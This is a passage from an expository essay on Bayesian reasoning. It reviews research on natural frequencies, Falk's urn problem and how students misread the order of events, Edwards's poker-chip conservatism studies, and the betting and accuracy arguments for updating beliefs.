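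The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made the stronger claim that people have evolved reasoning mechanisms that take in frequencies and produce frequencies. Their main evidence was that people were much more accurate when a problem asked how many people in a population had a disease, instead of asking for one person's probability.

The rival explanation, which psychologists call the nested sets account, is that counts make part–whole relations visible. Readers can easily see that the 8 women are part of the 10 with cancer, and that the 10 are part of the 1,000. The 80% in the other version hides this because it doesn't show how large the group is. If the account is right, anything else that makes the groups clear should work as well as frequencies.

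Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tested this in 2001 by changing the question. According to Fenwick and colleagues, the new question got people to work out both parts of the fraction, the larger group and the subset that the question is about. Accuracy rose even without natural frequencies. Other researchers on this side have used "chances", as in "a woman has 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and in 8 of those 10 her test is positive". This wording describes one person's probability but uses the same whole numbers as the version with counts.

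Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that their critics had confused natural frequencies with frequencies in general, most of which do not preserve the base rate. They also said that simpler arithmetic and visible subsets had been part of their account from the start. They are right about the arithmetic, since the 1995 paper derives most of its predictions from the number of arithmetic steps and predicted that percentages of a group would not help. Both sides therefore agree that counts simplify the arithmetic and show who belongs to which group. They still disagree about whether human evolution is part of the explanation.

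If the mind handles counts automatically, a person's general ability should matter little once a problem is given in counts. But Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found in a study of 342 college students that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer tested the two accounts this way in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, and also found that individual differences in thinking predict success. Gary Brase, who favours the evolutionary account, answers that people still have to turn a written problem into a form that suits the mind, and that able people are better at this. He may be right, but his answer makes the account much harder to test.

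The evidence on numeracy is also mixed. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2015), an editorial introducing a collection of studies, describes one in which grids of counts helped medical patients with low numeracy more than other patients. People using a grid don't have to do the reading and have less to add, so grids may help people who don't benefit from counts in a paragraph of text.

Brase also predicts that pictures of separate, countable things will work best, because they resemble real experience. Sirota and other colleagues compared more and less realistic icons in the same kind of diagram and found no evidence that realism helped. In earlier experiments, Eichler and colleagues found that countable objects helped, but visible part–whole relations helped much more.

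The most telling case may be a different question about the same women, which asks for the probability that a woman has cancer and also tests positive. Stegmüller and colleagues (2024) asked about joint probabilities like this one in *How general is the natural frequency effect*. According to Fenwick and colleagues, people did better with probabilities than with counts in three of the five presentations tested. In those three, the probability version displayed the joint probability directly, while people given counts had to find two numbers and combine them. If the mind were built for counts, people should have done better with them here too. The result fits more easily with the view that people do best with whichever format leaves them the least work, and that counts happen to be that format for the mammography problem. The experiments can be explained without evolution, though they don't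 show that it played no part.

### Wording and causal stories

Studies that compare probabilities with counts usually change the wording of the problem as well as the numbers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's probability version asks about one woman with a positive mammogram. Their count version asks about a new sample of women with positive mammograms, and how many "of these women" have cancer, which nearly shows the reader what to divide by. Sirota and colleagues have similarly criticized the field as a whole for wording that varies systematically with the format of the numbers.

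Wording can have a large effect. Fenwick and colleagues cite an experiment in which Alvitta Ottley and colleagues compared several versions of one problem, all in plain text. Accuracy ranged from about 5% to over 40%. Some versions added questions that led the reader through the problem, and others told it as a story. But clearer writing does not help everyone equally. Eric Johnson and Elisabet Tubau found that people with low numeracy succeeded only when both the text and the numbers were as clear as possible, while people with high numeracy also managed harder versions.

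The number of steps also matters. Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, argue that success depends on how many operations the solver must perform and on whether the question matches the form of the data. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in their review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, note that performance fell sharply when a problem needed more than one operation, even when the operations were simple additions or subtractions of whole numbers.

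Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum kept the numbers in the problem the same but changed the story. The usual version doesn't explain why a healthy woman would get a positive mammogram. Theirs included a cause, a harmless cyst that shows up on the scan. Correct answers rose from 16% to 42%, nearly as large an effect as counts had in Salzburg. They argued that people think about such problems in terms of causes, and make mistakes when they can't connect a number to a cause. When cancer is the only apparent cause of a positive test, the result looks like proof of cancer, but when people know of a second cause, they can see that they have to compare the two.

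Later results have been mixed. Brett Hayes and colleagues found that causal information sometimes brought people's answers closer to the right one but did not reliably lead them to it. They concluded that a causal story draws attention to particular numbers, presumably the false-positive rate here, but does not ensure that people combine all three. Noticing the false positives is better than answering "80%", but a person who notices them may still just subtract the false-positive rate from 80%.

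### Why most people still fail with counts

Three-quarters of people in the meta-analysis got the problem wrong even with natural frequencies. Most were university students, so the difficulty cannot be adding 8 and 95. Talboy and Schneider's explanation, that people divide by a number they have already seen, accounts for some of the errors. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found that many people also go wrong because they discard the counts.

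Weber and colleagues tested 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics. Each student solved one problem stated in probabilities and one stated in counts, and wrote down every calculation. In one problem, 10 out of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin, and all 10 have fresh needle marks. Of the 99,990 people who are not addicted, 190 also have fresh needle marks. The proportion of people with needle marks who are addicted is therefore 10/(10 + 190), or 5%. The researchers asked for a "proportion" so that students could answer with counts or a percentage.

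Of the students given counts, 49% converted them into probabilities. They turned "10 out of 100,000" into 0.01% and "190 out of 99,990" into 0.19%, and then needed the long formula, which they could have avoided by keeping the counts. Only 9% of these students got the right answer, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. Only 18% of the students given probabilities translated them into counts. Of these, 53% got the right answer, compared with 13% of those who did not translate.

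Weber and colleagues attribute this to the Einstellung effect, the tendency to keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available. In experiments by the psychologist Abraham Luchins in the 1940s, people learned a complicated way to measure out water with three jars. Most kept using it on later problems that had an easy solution, and many could not solve a problem that only the easy method could solve. German schools teach probability mainly through percentages and probability trees, and the textbooks use counts less and less as students get older. The researchers suspect that some students also don't see counts as quite proper mathematics.

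The 42 students preparing to teach in academic secondary schools, whose training included more demanding mathematics courses, solved 50% of the problems, compared with 21% for the others. But they were no more likely to calculate with counts (32% against 35%).

The students chose their own method, so the gap between 9% and 61% does not prove that switching caused the failures. Those who kept the counts may already have seen how to solve the problem. The scoring might also exaggerate the gap. When a student's working mixed the two formats, the researchers classed it as counts if the student had added two whole numbers, and anyone who adds 10 and 190 has already found the right denominator.

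Conversion also explains only some of the errors. If every student had kept the counts and done as well as those who did, 39% would still have been wrong, compared with the actual 64%. When given counts, students solved 51% of the heroin problems but only 22% of the others, which asked what proportion of drunk drivers cause an accident. Weber and colleagues attribute this difference to the second question's sentence structure, which was harder to follow.

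## The two-ball urn and the order of events

An urn contains two white balls and two black balls. Someone draws two of them without looking, one after the other, and doesn't put the first one back. If the first ball is white, what is the probability that the second is white? And if the second ball is white, what is the probability that the first was white?

Both answers are 1/3. The problem comes from Ruma Falk, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Falk reports in *Conditional Probabilities* (1986) that students easily answer the first question, but many get the second wrong or refuse to answer it. Heavy arithmetic can't be the obstacle, because the problem has only four balls and no percentages.

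A reader can check the answers by labeling the balls W1, W2, B1 and B2 and listing every possible pair in the order drawn. There are 12 pairs, all equally likely.

| | Second ball white | Second ball black |
|---|---|---|
| First ball white | W1W2, W2W1 | W1B1, W1B2, W2B1, W2B2 |
| First ball black | B1W1, B1W2, B2W1, B2W2 | B1B2, B2B1 |

The first question is about the top row, where the second ball is white in two of the six pairs, so the probability is 2/6. The second question is about the left-hand column, where the first ball is white in two of the six pairs, so the probability is again 2/6.

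Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The prior probability that the first ball is white is 1/2, and the likelihood of a white second ball is then 1/3. The second ball is white in six of the 12 pairs, so the denominator is 1/2:

P(first white | second white) = 1/3 × 1/2 / (1/2) = 1/3.

The prior and the denominator are equal, so they cancel, and the two conditional probabilities are the same. A student who transposes the conditional will therefore still answer both questions correctly. A student who gets only the second one wrong must have some other difficulty.

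### "The first ball doesn't care"

Some of the students Falk describes called the second question "meaningless", because they thought a later event could not be the condition for an earlier one. Most of those who answered said 1/2. They argued that nobody had yet drawn the second ball when the first left the urn, and that "the first ball doesn't care whether the second is white or black". Falk replies that the ball doesn't care, "but we do". Once we know that the second ball was white, the first must have been one of the other three, and only one of those is white.

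The students are right that the second draw cannot change the first. Their mistake is to read "given" as "after" or "caused by", when it means "among the cases in which". (Bayes also gave this order of events a separate argument, though he got the right answer.)

People who answer 1/2 have left the prior unchanged, a mistake people seldom make in the mammography problem. Most people accept that a test result is evidence about whether the woman already had the disease, and many give it too much weight. So they can reason backwards in time when the situation is familiar. Falk recommends reminding students of familiar cases, such as doctors inferring diseases from later symptoms and archaeologists revising their views of ancient events after a new excavation. Perhaps the urn problem is harder because people know that a medical test is meant to reveal a disease but don't think of the second ball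 as a test of the first.

Mathematics education researchers Gras and Totohasina distinguished two beliefs that could cause the error. Díaz, Batanero and Contreras (2010), in *Teaching Independence and Conditional Probability*, describe them as the chronological conception, in which the condition must come first in time, and the causal conception, in which the condition must be the cause. A falling barometer comes before a storm but doesn't cause it, so a student with only the chronological belief would have no trouble with the probability of a storm given a falling barometer. Both beliefs rule out the condition in the second urn question, so an answer of 1/2 doesn't show which one a student holds.

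Teaching may be partly responsible. Borovcnik (1986), in *Revising Probabilities According to New Information*, calls the error the "Falk phenomenon" and points out that courses usually apply conditional probability only to what happens next, until they reach Bayes' theorem. Teachers also tend to explain independence as a lack of causal influence. A student who has learned this will reason that the second ball has no influence on the first, so the second ball's colour is irrelevant.

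### The error in school

In the main study comparing age groups on the urn problem, older pupils did worse than younger ones. *The Evolution with Age of Probabilistic, Intuitively Based Misconceptions* (Fischbein and Schnarch, 1997) reports tests of 20 Israeli pupils in each of four school grades, from age 10 to age 17, and 18 college students training to teach mathematics. None of them had studied probability.

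The researchers turned Falk's questions into a story about two children who each have a box of marbles. Yoav draws a white marble, keeps it out and draws again. Galit draws a marble, puts it aside without looking, and then draws a white one. The researchers asked whether Yoav's second marble was less likely to be white than black, equally likely to be either, or more likely to be white, and they asked the same about Galit's first marble. The correct answer to both questions is "less likely".

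| Answers | Grade 5 | Grade 7 | Grade 9 | Grade 11 | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45% | 50% | 35% | 30% | 39% |
| Yoav right, Galit wrong | 5% | 30% | 35% | 70% | 44% |
| "Equally likely" both times | 25% | 15% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 25% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 17% |

The number of pupils who made the typical error, shown in the second row, rose from one in grade 5 to 14 in grade 11. Part of the rise occurred because only pupils who got Yoav's marble right could make this error, and just half of the youngest group did. But even among pupils who got Yoav's marble right, the error became more common from grade 5 to grade 11. In this group, 1 out of 10 got Galit's marble wrong in grade 5, 6 out of 16 in grade 7, 7 out of 14 in grade 9 and 14 out of 20 in grade 11. Among the college students who got Yoav's marble right, 8 out of 15 got Galit's wrong.

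Fischbein and Schnarch argue that pupils rely more on the principle of cause and effect as they grow up, and apply it here because it works almost everywhere else. This is plausible, but the groups were small and the researchers chose not to interpret the reasons pupils gave. The younger children may not have understood the problem any better than the older ones. A ten-year-old who thinks "one white marble is gone, so there are fewer white ones" will get both questions right without noticing that they differ. The trend may also be unusual. In *Probabilistic Misconceptions*, Rubel gave pupils in the same four grades a set of probability problems and found that most of the common errors were stable across ages.

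Older pupils do better on questions that run forwards in time. In *How Can Teachers Build Notions of Conditional Probability and Independence?*, Tarr and Lannin (2005) describe Fischbein and Gazit's teaching experiment with 285 pupils. On problems about drawing without replacement, about 24% of fifth-graders, 43% of sixth-graders and 71% of seventh-graders answered correctly.

In 1997, Tarr and Jones proposed four levels of understanding for such problems and checked them in interviews with 15 pupils in grades 4 to 8. One task that illustrates the levels uses a jar of four grape sweets, three cherry, two apple and one lemon. Someone eats a grape sweet from the jar, and the pupil says whether the chance of drawing each flavour has changed.

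- At level 1, pupils ignore the numbers. One might say that grape is still likely because it is a favourite flavour.
- At level 2, pupils see that the chance of grape has fallen but think the others are the same, "because there's still the same number of those in the jar".
- At level 3, pupils see that every chance has changed, but compare the flavours loosely, for example by noticing that cherry is now level with grape.
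- At level 4, pupils give the numbers, such as 4 out of 10 for grape before and 3 out of 9 afterwards.

To move from level 2 to level 3, pupils have to attend to the total, which people also overlook when they leave out the denominator in a screening problem. Pupils can learn to do this fairly quickly. Tarr taught 26 fifth-graders for nine days, and the number at level 3 or 4 rose from 7 to 22. The gains were still there seven weeks later.

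After the lessons, some pupils described the chance of an apple sweet as "20% out of 90%", a notation nobody had taught them. They had given each of the ten sweets 10%, so the two apple sweets had 20% and the nine remaining sweets had 90%. Dividing 20 by 90 gives 2/9, the right answer, although Tarr and Lannin call the expression mathematically incorrect. The pupils had found a version of the definition of conditional probability for themselves, though only after more than a week of lessons on the subject.

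All of these tasks are about the next draw. A pupil at level 4 could still answer 1/2 to Falk's second question, as university students often do.

### University students and future teachers

Spanish researchers gave Falk's questions, with black balls in place of white, to 414 first-year psychology students and 196 future mathematics teachers (Batanero, Contreras and Díaz, 2012, *Sesgos en el Razonamiento Sobre Probabilidad Condicional e Implicaciones Para la Enseñanza*). The psychology students had studied conditional probability for about two weeks, roughly a month earlier. Of the future teachers, 95 were in the last year of a mathematics degree and 101 were taking a master's degree in teaching.

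| Answer | Psychology: second ball given first | Psychology: first ball given second | Teachers: second ball given first | Teachers: first ball given second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (correct) | 68.8% | 23.9% | 64.3% | 29.6% |
| 1/2 | 5.6% | 36.5% | 3.6% | 32.7% |
| 1/6 | 16.9% | 9.2% | 26.5% | 12.8% |
| 1/4 | 7.3% | not offered | 4.1% | not offered |
| "Cannot be calculated" | not offered | 24.9% | not offered | 20.8% |
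| No answer | 1.4% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 4.1% |

In both groups, the success rate fell by more than half on the backward question. The psychologists scored 23.9%, about what they would have scored by guessing among the four options. The drop may be slightly exaggerated, because only the backward question offered "cannot be calculated", which may have attracted students who would otherwise have worked out an answer. But both questions offered 1/2, and it went from one of the least popular answers on the forward question to the most popular on the backward one.

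A different mistake is to answer 1/6, the joint probability that both balls are black (1/2 × 1/3). The future teachers gave this answer more often than the psychologists did, perhaps because they were quicker to multiply along the branches of a tree and forgot to divide.

More training in mathematics made little difference. Díaz, Contreras and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluación de Sesgos en el Razonamiento sobre Probabilidad Condicional en Futuros Profesores*, counted the kinds of error that each of the same future teachers made on seven questions, including the backward urn question. Only 13 of the 196 made none. The mathematics students made an average of 2.28 kinds of error, and the master's students made 2.32.

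Ordinary teaching doesn't seem to remove the error either. Díaz and Batanero (2009), in *University Students' Knowledge and Biases in Conditional Probability Reasoning*, tested 177 psychology students before formal lessons on conditional probability and 206 after them. The second group understood the formal ideas better and solved more problems, but did little better on questions designed to expose errors such as the belief that B must happen before A in P(A|B). In an earlier study of 591 participants, Díaz Batanero (2007), in *Validación de un cuestionario de razonamiento probabilistico condicional*, found that formal knowledge of conditional probability was unrelated to these errors.

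### Three obstacles

Reading a condition as a cause, one of the difficulties students have with conditional probability, can also occur in problems without a sequence of draws. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to compare two probabilities: that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, and that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. People regarded blue eyes as equally common in both generations, which makes the two probabilities equal. For example, if 30 mothers and 30 daughters in 100 families have blue eyes, and both do in 20 of the families, each probability is 20/30. But most people thought the first probability was higher, because eye colour passes from mother to daughter.

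Another difficulty is identifying the conditioning event, which is exactly what we have learned. Falk illustrates this with three cards in a hat. One is blue on both sides, one is green on both sides, and one is blue on one side and green on the other. Someone draws a card and lays it on the table, and the upper side is blue. The task is to find the probability that the other side is also blue.

The probability that the card is all blue is 2/3, because we have learned that a randomly chosen side is blue, and two of the three blue sides belong to the all-blue card. Most people say 1/2, because the card can't be the all-green one and two cards remain. That would be correct if a friend had looked at both sides of the card and told us only whether it was the all-green one, since the answer "no" would leave the other two cards equally likely. As Falk puts it, "how do we know it" also matters,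 which is close to Shafer's point that updating requires a protocol.

It can be hard to tell which of these difficulties a student has. In another question on the Spanish test, a ball rolls into one of two channels. The first channel leads only to exit R, and the second leads to R or B with equal probability. The ball comes out at R, and the problem is to find the probability that it went through the first channel. The answer is 2/3, but 76.8% of the psychologists and 67.3% of the future teachers chose 0.50. Díaz and colleagues count this as the time-order error, in which the student ignores where the ball came out. But a student who took the exit into account could also get 0.50 by treating the two routes to R as equally likely.

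Students also confuse independent events with mutually exclusive ones. Events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and mutually exclusive if they can't both happen. A six on a die and heads on a coin are independent and can happen together. Mutually exclusive events with probabilities above zero are never independent, because if one happens, the probability of the other drops to zero.

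Batanero and colleagues tested this with a Spanish pack of 40 cards, with one king in each of its four suits. They asked whether drawing a king is independent of drawing a card from the suit of coins. The events are independent because one card in ten is a king, both in the whole pack and among the coins. But 28.5% of the psychologists and 32.1% of the future teachers said the events are not independent because the pack contains a king of coins. The mathematics students made this mistake more often (41.1%) than the master's students (23.8%). In Falk's urn, a white first ball and a white second ball are neither independent nor mutually exclusive. Both can happen, but each lowers the probability of the other from 1/2 to 1/3.

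### What teachers can do

One response is to hide the first marble. When Galit's marble is under a cup, its colour is still unknown, so it is easier to see that the question is about what we know. Fischbein and Schnarch used this wording but didn't compare it with Falk's, so we can't tell how much it helped. A teacher could also offer a bet on the hidden marble. A student who believes the probability is 1/2 should accept an even-money bet on white whenever the second marble is white, but will lose about 200 of every 300 such bets. The bet also answers students who call the question meaningless, since they have to decide whether to take it. Neither Falk nor Fischbein and Schnarch tested a bet.

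A smaller urn, with one white ball and one black, may show students even faster that the second draw gives information about the first. If both balls are drawn without replacement and the second is white, the first must have been black.

Borovcnik proposed teaching students a new relation, in which one event "favours" another if it makes the other more probable, and "disfavours" it if it makes the other less probable. The relation always holds in both directions, because E favours F when P(E and F) is greater than P(E) × P(F), and swapping E and F doesn't change that condition. Students already accept that a white first ball makes a white second ball less likely, and it follows that a white second ball makes a white first ball less likely too. Borovcnik did not test this remedy.

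Listing the 12 pairs lets students see that the two questions use the same list. Díaz and colleagues recommend lists, tree diagrams, and experiments in which students work in pairs, repeat a draw many times and count only the trials that fit the condition. With the urn, students would throw out every trial in which the second ball is black. Doing this gives "given" a concrete meaning, but this advice is also untested on the urn.

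Area diagrams leave out the order of events. In *The Turtleback Diagram for Conditional Probability*, Yan and Davis (2018) cut a disc with straight lines into regions whose areas are joint probabilities, and they collected data on undergraduates' use of the diagram. For the urn, the regions would be 1/6 for two white balls, 1/3 for white then black, 1/3 for black then white, and 1/6 for two black. The regions where the second ball is white have a total area of 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. The region where both balls are white has an area of 1/6, which is a third of that total. The unit square, which also represents joint probabilities as areas, has been better than a tree at helping students find the denominator in screening problems.

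Some evidence supports addressing the misconceptions directly. Tarr and Lannin describe a 1998 study in which Castro compared two kinds of teaching. Some classes got a clear, orderly presentation of the mathematics that took no account of what students already believed. In the others, teachers drew out students' own ideas and had students reflect on them. Misconceptions about conditional probability and independence persisted more in the classes that got the orderly presentation.

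## Bags of poker chips and the step to updating

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and colleagues at the University of Michigan began to study how people revise their beliefs, which the screening and urn problems do not test. They asked people for an opinion, then asked them to revise it as evidence came in. Their best-known task uses two bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, then repeatedly draws a chip, shows it and puts it back. After 12 draws, 8 red and 4 blue, participants are asked how likely it is that the chips are coming from the mostly red bag.

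A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other one, so each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3. Each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7, which cancels out one red chip. The likelihood ratio for all 12 chips is therefore

(7/3)^8 × (3/7)^4 = (7/3)^4 = 2,401/81 = 29.6.

The prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 29.6 to 1, and the probability is 29.6/30.6, or about 97%. Only the surplus of four red chips matters, so four red chips and no blue ones would give the same answer, as would 104 red and 100 blue, even though the proportions of red chips are very different.

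### How far people moved

Most people say between 70% and 80%, as Edwards reported in a 1968 review, *Conservatism in human information processing* (republished online in 2013). They move in the right direction but not far enough, which Edwards called conservatism. He roughly estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. If they need two, the four surplus red chips count as two and their answer would be 84%, and if they need five, the chips count as less than one and their answer would be 66%.

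In *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, a report for the US Air Force, Edwards (1965) explains how the group came to use the bags. In their first experiment, an imitation military game, people watched dots build up on a display like a radar screen and judged which of four hypotheses was true. They had to consult 48 probabilities, and nobody became nearly as certain as the evidence justified. The researchers wondered whether the game was too complicated, so they looked for the simplest task that still involved revising an opinion.

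In the simpler version, five male undergraduates saw ten bags of 100 chips. The experimenter told them how many bags were mostly red and gave the exact proportions of chips. If a student's opening estimate did not match the share of mostly red bags, the experimenter explained why it should, so everyone started from the same prior. The students then saw 20 chips drawn from one bag and gave a new estimate after each chip. They did this 24 times and never learned which bag the chips came from.

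The students were still conservative, though less so than in the military game. When Bayes' theorem gave more than 99.9%, they said between 80% and 90%. Four of the five were also very consistent. One student's estimates for the 70% bags would have been correct if the bags had been only 51% to 55% red. A simple model fitted the data fairly well. In this model, people behave as if they raise the likelihood ratio to a power below one before multiplying it by the prior odds. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism did not depend on the prior or on the number of chips, but was weaker when each chip was less informative.

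### Why they moved too little

Two of the main explanations differ on which step goes wrong. In the misperception account, people underestimate the strength of the evidence from a red chip but combine the chips correctly. In the misaggregation account, they judge one chip correctly but cannot combine several.

*A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) reviews the evidence for both explanations. Misperception has some support. When people are asked how often each kind of sample would occur, their answers are too even, and their posteriors are roughly what Bayes' theorem would produce from those answers. Edwards objected that the questions were about whole samples. Anyone who estimates how often 12 draws produce 8 red chips must already combine 12 chips, so the answer may contain the misaggregation it was supposed to rule out.

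The evidence for misaggregation comes from experiments in which people judged the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and also gave their own posterior odds. When the researchers multiplied the separate ratios, they got closer to the correct answer than people's own posteriors did. This happened in laboratory tasks, medical diagnosis and simulated military intelligence. Edwards proposed that the Air Force have experts judge each item and a computer combine their judgements. In a later report, *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, he found that this arrangement did far better than people who did both jobs.

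Du Charme thought that neither account explained why people respond almost correctly to the first chip in a sequence. As Du Charme acknowledged, though, misaggregation may explain it, because the prior odds in those experiments were 1:1 and multiplying by one is easy. Du Charme suspected instead that people avoid extreme numbers. In two experiments, people saw evidence from one of two overlapping bell curves and gave odds on which curve it came from. They revised the odds correctly between about 10:1 and 1:10, but too little outside that range.

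This reluctance cannot fully explain the poker chip results, because most people stop well short of 10:1 odds (a probability of 91%) after 8 red and 4 blue. In an experiment by Mary Ann Price Swain and Edwards, fifteen students estimated the probabilities by dividing 100 washers between two pegs, by stating odds aloud, or by setting a pointer on a scale of odds. On average, the three groups behaved as if the 70% bag were 55%, 56% and 57% red. With those figures, the answers after 8 red and 4 blue would be 69%, 72% and 76%. Odds helped a little, perhaps because they have no upper limit, but most of the conservatism remained.

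People may also doubt what the experimenter tells them. Suppose a participant is 80% sure that the description of the bags is true, and otherwise expects half the chips to be red whichever bag they come from. The probability of a red chip is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66% for the mostly red bag and 34% for the other, so one red chip should raise the participant's probability for the mostly red bag to 66% instead of 70%. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that suspecting the evidence might mean nothing, as this participant does, leads to under-reaction to surprises in every experiment, and that no kind of suspicion leads to over-reaction in every experiment. If distrust is the cause, some of the conservatism is a reasonable response to an odd situation. But distrust would not explain why multiplying people's own likelihood ratios together improves on their posteriors.

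### Weak evidence has the opposite effect

Edwards's group noticed that people updated too far when the evidence was almost worthless. Later researchers rarely followed this up. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, cite a survey of more than 500 sets of experimental conditions, none with a signal less than 60% reliable. They therefore gave 500 people a version of the bag task with 16 strengths of evidence, some much weaker than this. Each person started at 50% and saw one signal at a time.

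People moved too far when the signal should have taken them to less than 60%, and not far enough when it should have taken them to 67% or more. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The researchers measure strength by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and find that people perceive a signal of strength S as if its strength were

0.88 × S^0.76.

By this formula, perception is accurate when the correct answer is 64%. It predicts that people will say about 68.5% after one chip from the 70% bag, which is close to correct and agrees with Du Charme's point about first chips. A single signal that should move them to 97% moves them only to about 90%. That is still well above the usual answer for 8 red and 4 blue chips, so the strength of the evidence explains only part of the conservatism. In another condition, people also gave too little weight to the number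 of signals, which fits misaggregation.

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people have only a vague sense of how strong a signal is, so they treat every signal as if it were closer to average. People with lower scores on a reasoning test made larger errors in both directions, and practice within the experiment reduced both errors. The pattern also appeared in the prices of sports bets and stock options, where people had much more money at stake. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little just before the end.

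Averages also hide large differences between people. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses choices made by Californian participants and estimates that 50% gave too much weight to the evidence, 29% gave too much to the prior, and 21% weighed the two correctly on average. The last group did worst overall because their choices were so erratic. A population can contain both kinds of error, so base-rate neglect in the mammography problem need not contradict conservatism.

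### What the theorem leaves open

Before the first draw, a participant can use Bayes' theorem to work out that P(mostly red | 8 red and 4 blue) is 97%. Every probability in that calculation is one the participant holds at that moment, and none of them has changed. Then the chips come out, and the participant needs a new probability for the mostly red bag. Updating is the rule that supplies it:

new P(H) = old P(H|E), where E is everything the person has learned.

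Someone who sees the chips and says the bag is 75% likely to be mostly red and 25% likely to be mostly blue hasn't broken any law of probability. The two numbers add up to 100%, and the person's new probabilities may fit Bayes' theorem among themselves. Any mistake is in how the new probabilities relate to the old ones.

A participant can therefore give a conservative answer either because they have the wrong conditional probability in mind or because they have the right one and fail to adopt it when the chips appear. One could separate the two by asking beforehand, "If 8 of 12 chips turn out to be red, how likely is the mostly red bag?" A person who says 75% both before and after the draws has updated correctly, but with a mistaken conditional probability. Edwards asked for opinions only at the start and after each draw, so he could not tell these people apart from those who fail to update.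 If Edwards was right about misaggregation, many of his conservative participants updated correctly but were bad at arithmetic.

### The betting argument

Since the theorem does not require people to update, philosophers have looked for other reasons why they should. The best-known argument, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973, shows that a person who plans to update in any other way will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

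Take a single draw. After a red chip, the mostly red bag has a probability of 70%, but a conservative person plans to say 60%. A bookmaker who knows this can offer two bets before the draw:

1. The person pays £70 for a ticket worth £100 if the bag is the mostly red one. If the chip is blue, the bet is off and the bookmaker returns the £70.
2. The person bets £5 at even money that the chip will be red.

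Both are fair by the person's own probabilities. If the chip is red, the bookmaker offers £60 for the ticket. The person now thinks it is worth exactly that, so they sell it.

| | Red chip | Blue chip |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | −£10 | £0 |
| Bet on the colour | +£5 | −£5 |
| Total | −£5 | −£5 |

The person loses £5 either way. Against someone who plans to say 80%, the bookmaker keeps the same bet on the colour but reverses the ticket trade, buying the ticket for £70 and then selling it back for £80 if the chip is red. Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that a bookmaker who knows no more than the person cannot guarantee a loss for someone who plans to update.

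The argument assumes that people's probabilities are the prices at which they will bet, and that the bookmaker knows their plan. Without knowing the plan, the bookmaker cannot tell whether to sell or buy the ticket first, so someone with no fixed plan escapes the trap, as Bas van Fraassen pointed out. The argument also assumes that the possible pieces of evidence are settled in advance and that the person learns exactly one of them for certain. This is much the same as the protocol that Shafer found missing from Bayes's essay.

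David Christensen raised a more basic objection. If two friends disagree about tomorrow's weather, a bookmaker can make a certain profit by betting with both of them, yet nobody thinks this makes their disagreement irrational. Christensen asked why a person's beliefs on Monday and Tuesday should have to fit together when two friends' beliefs do not. One answer is that a single person planning on Monday is responsible for both sets of bets. That is a good reason not to plan any other response to evidence, but a weaker reason to follow the plan on Tuesday if the person has second thoughts by then.

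### The accuracy argument

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument that doesn't rely on bets. They assume that people want their probabilities to be as close to the truth as possible, and ask which plan for responding to evidence a person should expect to do best by that standard.

One way to measure inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. Someone who gives the mostly red bag a probability of 70% gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if the bag is mostly red, and 0.7² = 0.49 if it isn't. Before the draw, a person can work out the average penalty for any plan. If the plan is to say r after a red chip and 1 − r after a blue one, the average is

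0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r².

| Plan after a red chip | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Stay at 50% | 0.25 |
| Say 60% | 0.22 |
| Say 70% | 0.21 |
| Say 80% | 0.22 |

Updating has the lowest expected penalty, and Greaves and Wallace prove that this holds in general. As in the betting argument, the possible evidence must be settled in advance. The result also depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the best plan would be to say 100% after a red chip, with an expected penalty of 0.30 compared with 0.42 for saying 70%. Greaves and Wallace exclude such measures because, under them, a person who is 70% sure of something would do best to claim certainty even without new evidence. Readers who don't accept that reason will not find the argument convincing.

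The expected penalty is also calculated from the person's own prior. Someone with a foolish prior should still expect updating to be the most accurate plan, and may be badly wrong. Both arguments concern whether people respond consistently to evidence, not which prior they should start with.

### When the evidence is uncertain

The rule for updating applies to evidence that a person learns for certain, but people often get only a glimpse. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule in the 1960s. Suppose someone sees a chip in dim light and comes away 80% sure that it is red. Jeffrey's rule takes an average of the two possible posteriors:

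new P(H) = 0.8 × P(H | red) + 0.2 × P(H | blue) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%.

If the person were certain that the chip was red, the rule would give 70%, the same as ordinary updating. The rule assumes that the glimpse changes only the person's opinion about the colour, and not how likely each bag would be if the colour were known. That assumption would fail if, for example, the experimenter had dimmed the light only when drawing from one of the bags.

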